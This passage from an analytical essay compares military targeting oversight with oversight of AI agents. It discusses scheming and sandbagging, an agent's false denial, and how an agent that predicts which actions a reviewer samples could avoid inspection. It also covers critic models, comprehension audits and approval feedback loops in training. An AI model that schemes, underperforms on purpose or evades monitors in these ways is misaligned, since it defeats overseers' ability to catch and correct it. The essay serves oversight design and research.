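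Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and less likely to try to fix harm they noticed. Accounting for these behaviors removed 84 percent of the gap across the five models tested.

The researchers then changed how they organized the teams. Naming a safety lead with the power to change any file raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15, and using both raised it by 32. Telling every agent that it was responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. On the news task, the safety lead helped less consistently, and combining the lead with a written specification worked best.

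These were AI agents, all using Claude models, with no careers or colleagues to worry about. For evidence about people, Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which participants who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

One objection to naming a responsible person is that an organization may do so to have someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The officer with 60 recommendations an hour lacks the power that the safety lead in the sepsis experiment had to change anything in the program, so making her more accountable would do little except frighten her. A better equivalent to the safety lead would be an officer who owns the target database, can remove any entry and can stop strikes on sites that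 nobody has recently checked. One person can still be wrong or absent, so the role needs a deputy and outside inspection.

### Where the analogy fails

These lessons all come from a field that mostly assumes machines make mistakes but do not scheme. An AI system schemes if it pursues a goal of its own and hides it from its overseers. Weapons doctrine considers deception by the enemy, who may use decoys or jamming. Coding agents face a similar threat from attackers who hide instructions in web pages, so military experience of testing against an inventive opponent is useful there. That experience is less useful against scheming, because a scheming AI system might behave well only because it has worked out that it is being tested, which munitions do not do.

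A capable AI model might behave differently in trials than in use. The usual statistics would then be unreliable, because a record of error-free trials is informative only if the system behaves the same way outside them. Transformer reported that OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, however, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, though flags count only behavior that the monitor detects. Anthropic wrote in its article on automatic mode that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. The false denial in OpenAI's monitoring case does not establish that the agent had such a goal.

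The possibility of scheming still changes how to design a check. A reviewer who examines 10 percent of an agent's actions will look at about 10 percent of its accidental errors, but if a scheming agent can predict which actions she will examine, she may see none of its harmful ones. Choosing actions at random is a reasonable defense against a plot that takes many harmful steps, but a poor one against a single disastrous act. An agent that needs 20 harmful steps has a 12 percent chance of avoiding inspection on all of them, while an agent that needs only one has a 90 percent chance.

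Human insiders may be a better military comparison for this danger than weapons. Armed forces vet people with access to secrets and require two people to act together around nuclear weapons, because a trusted person may turn out to be disloyal. Applying the two-person rule to AI would require more than two copies of the same model, since both might have the same hidden fault.

Weapons doctrine also assumes an overseer who can recognize the right answer. Given time and a clear photograph, an officer can tell a school bus from a missile launcher. Scalable oversight must also cover work that nobody can judge this way. Planted errors are of limited use for such work, because testers can only plant mistakes they understand.

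A third difference is that civilian approvals can change the system. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training makes the next model better at winning approval. An officer's careless approval affects one strike, but one that becomes training data could affect every copy of a model. Armed forces would face the same problem if they used officers' approvals to improve their targeting software.

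### A second model that argues against the target

Armed forces could most easily borrow from scalable oversight the idea of a critic, a second model that makes the best case against a target the first model proposes. Suppose the first model identifies a building as a headquarters because of radio signals and an old database entry. The critic might find that a commercial map shows a school there and that recent images show a painted playground. The officer can then look at the playground herself, even if she is no better than either model at analyzing imagery.

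Earlier research on debate suggests some design choices. One critique produced nearly all the benefit in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, so the models need not argue for several rounds. The critic should have sources that the first model did not use, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. It should probably not read the first model's justification either. Anthropic hides an agent's explanations from its checker so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. The checker also performed worse when it was shown both the explanations and the results of the agent's commands.

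Some operations are slow enough to allow this. Two arguments of 100 words each take about 50 seconds to read. An officer with 14 minutes for each proposal then has plenty of time to examine the evidence, but one with 86 seconds has only 36 seconds left. An officer facing thirty incoming missiles in a minute has no time to read them, so a critic could only act as an automatic veto, which might let a missile through.

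At a high tempo, the critic would help more by choosing which proposals people examine. The 20 reviewers from the earlier example could properly check 1,440 of their 10,000 daily proposals, and if they chose at random, they would find about 72 of the 500 errors. Suppose a critic objects to 80 percent of the wrong proposals and 10 percent of the right ones. It would raise 1,350 objections, just within the reviewers' capacity, and they would find 400 errors, while the other 100 would pass without a proper check.

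Those rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the critic shares most of the first model's blind spots and objects to only 20 percent of the wrong proposals, the reviewers would find little more than 100 errors. Even at the better rate, 70 percent of its objections would be mistaken, and tired officers might start dismissing them the way programmers dismiss permission requests. The existing evidence for critics comes from mathematics, code and factual questions, which don't involve an adversary jamming the sensors.

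Commanders could also ignore the critic. If CNN's sources are right, senior officers bypassed software warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, and they might have bypassed a more eloquent warning too. A military could require that an objection to striking a fixed building stop the strike until someone outside the targeting team has answered it in writing. This could delay a strike by hours, so commanders would want an exception for mobile launchers, and they would probably be tempted to use it for other targets too.

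Comprehension audits would not slow any strike, because they can take place afterwards. An auditor could choose a few recent approvals at random and ask the officer who gave each one to explain, without consulting the software, what the target was, what evidence supported it and what would have made her refuse. The audit would come too late for anyone killed by a mistaken strike, but if the officer could remember only a confidence score, her commander would have good reason to cut the number of proposals before the next shift.
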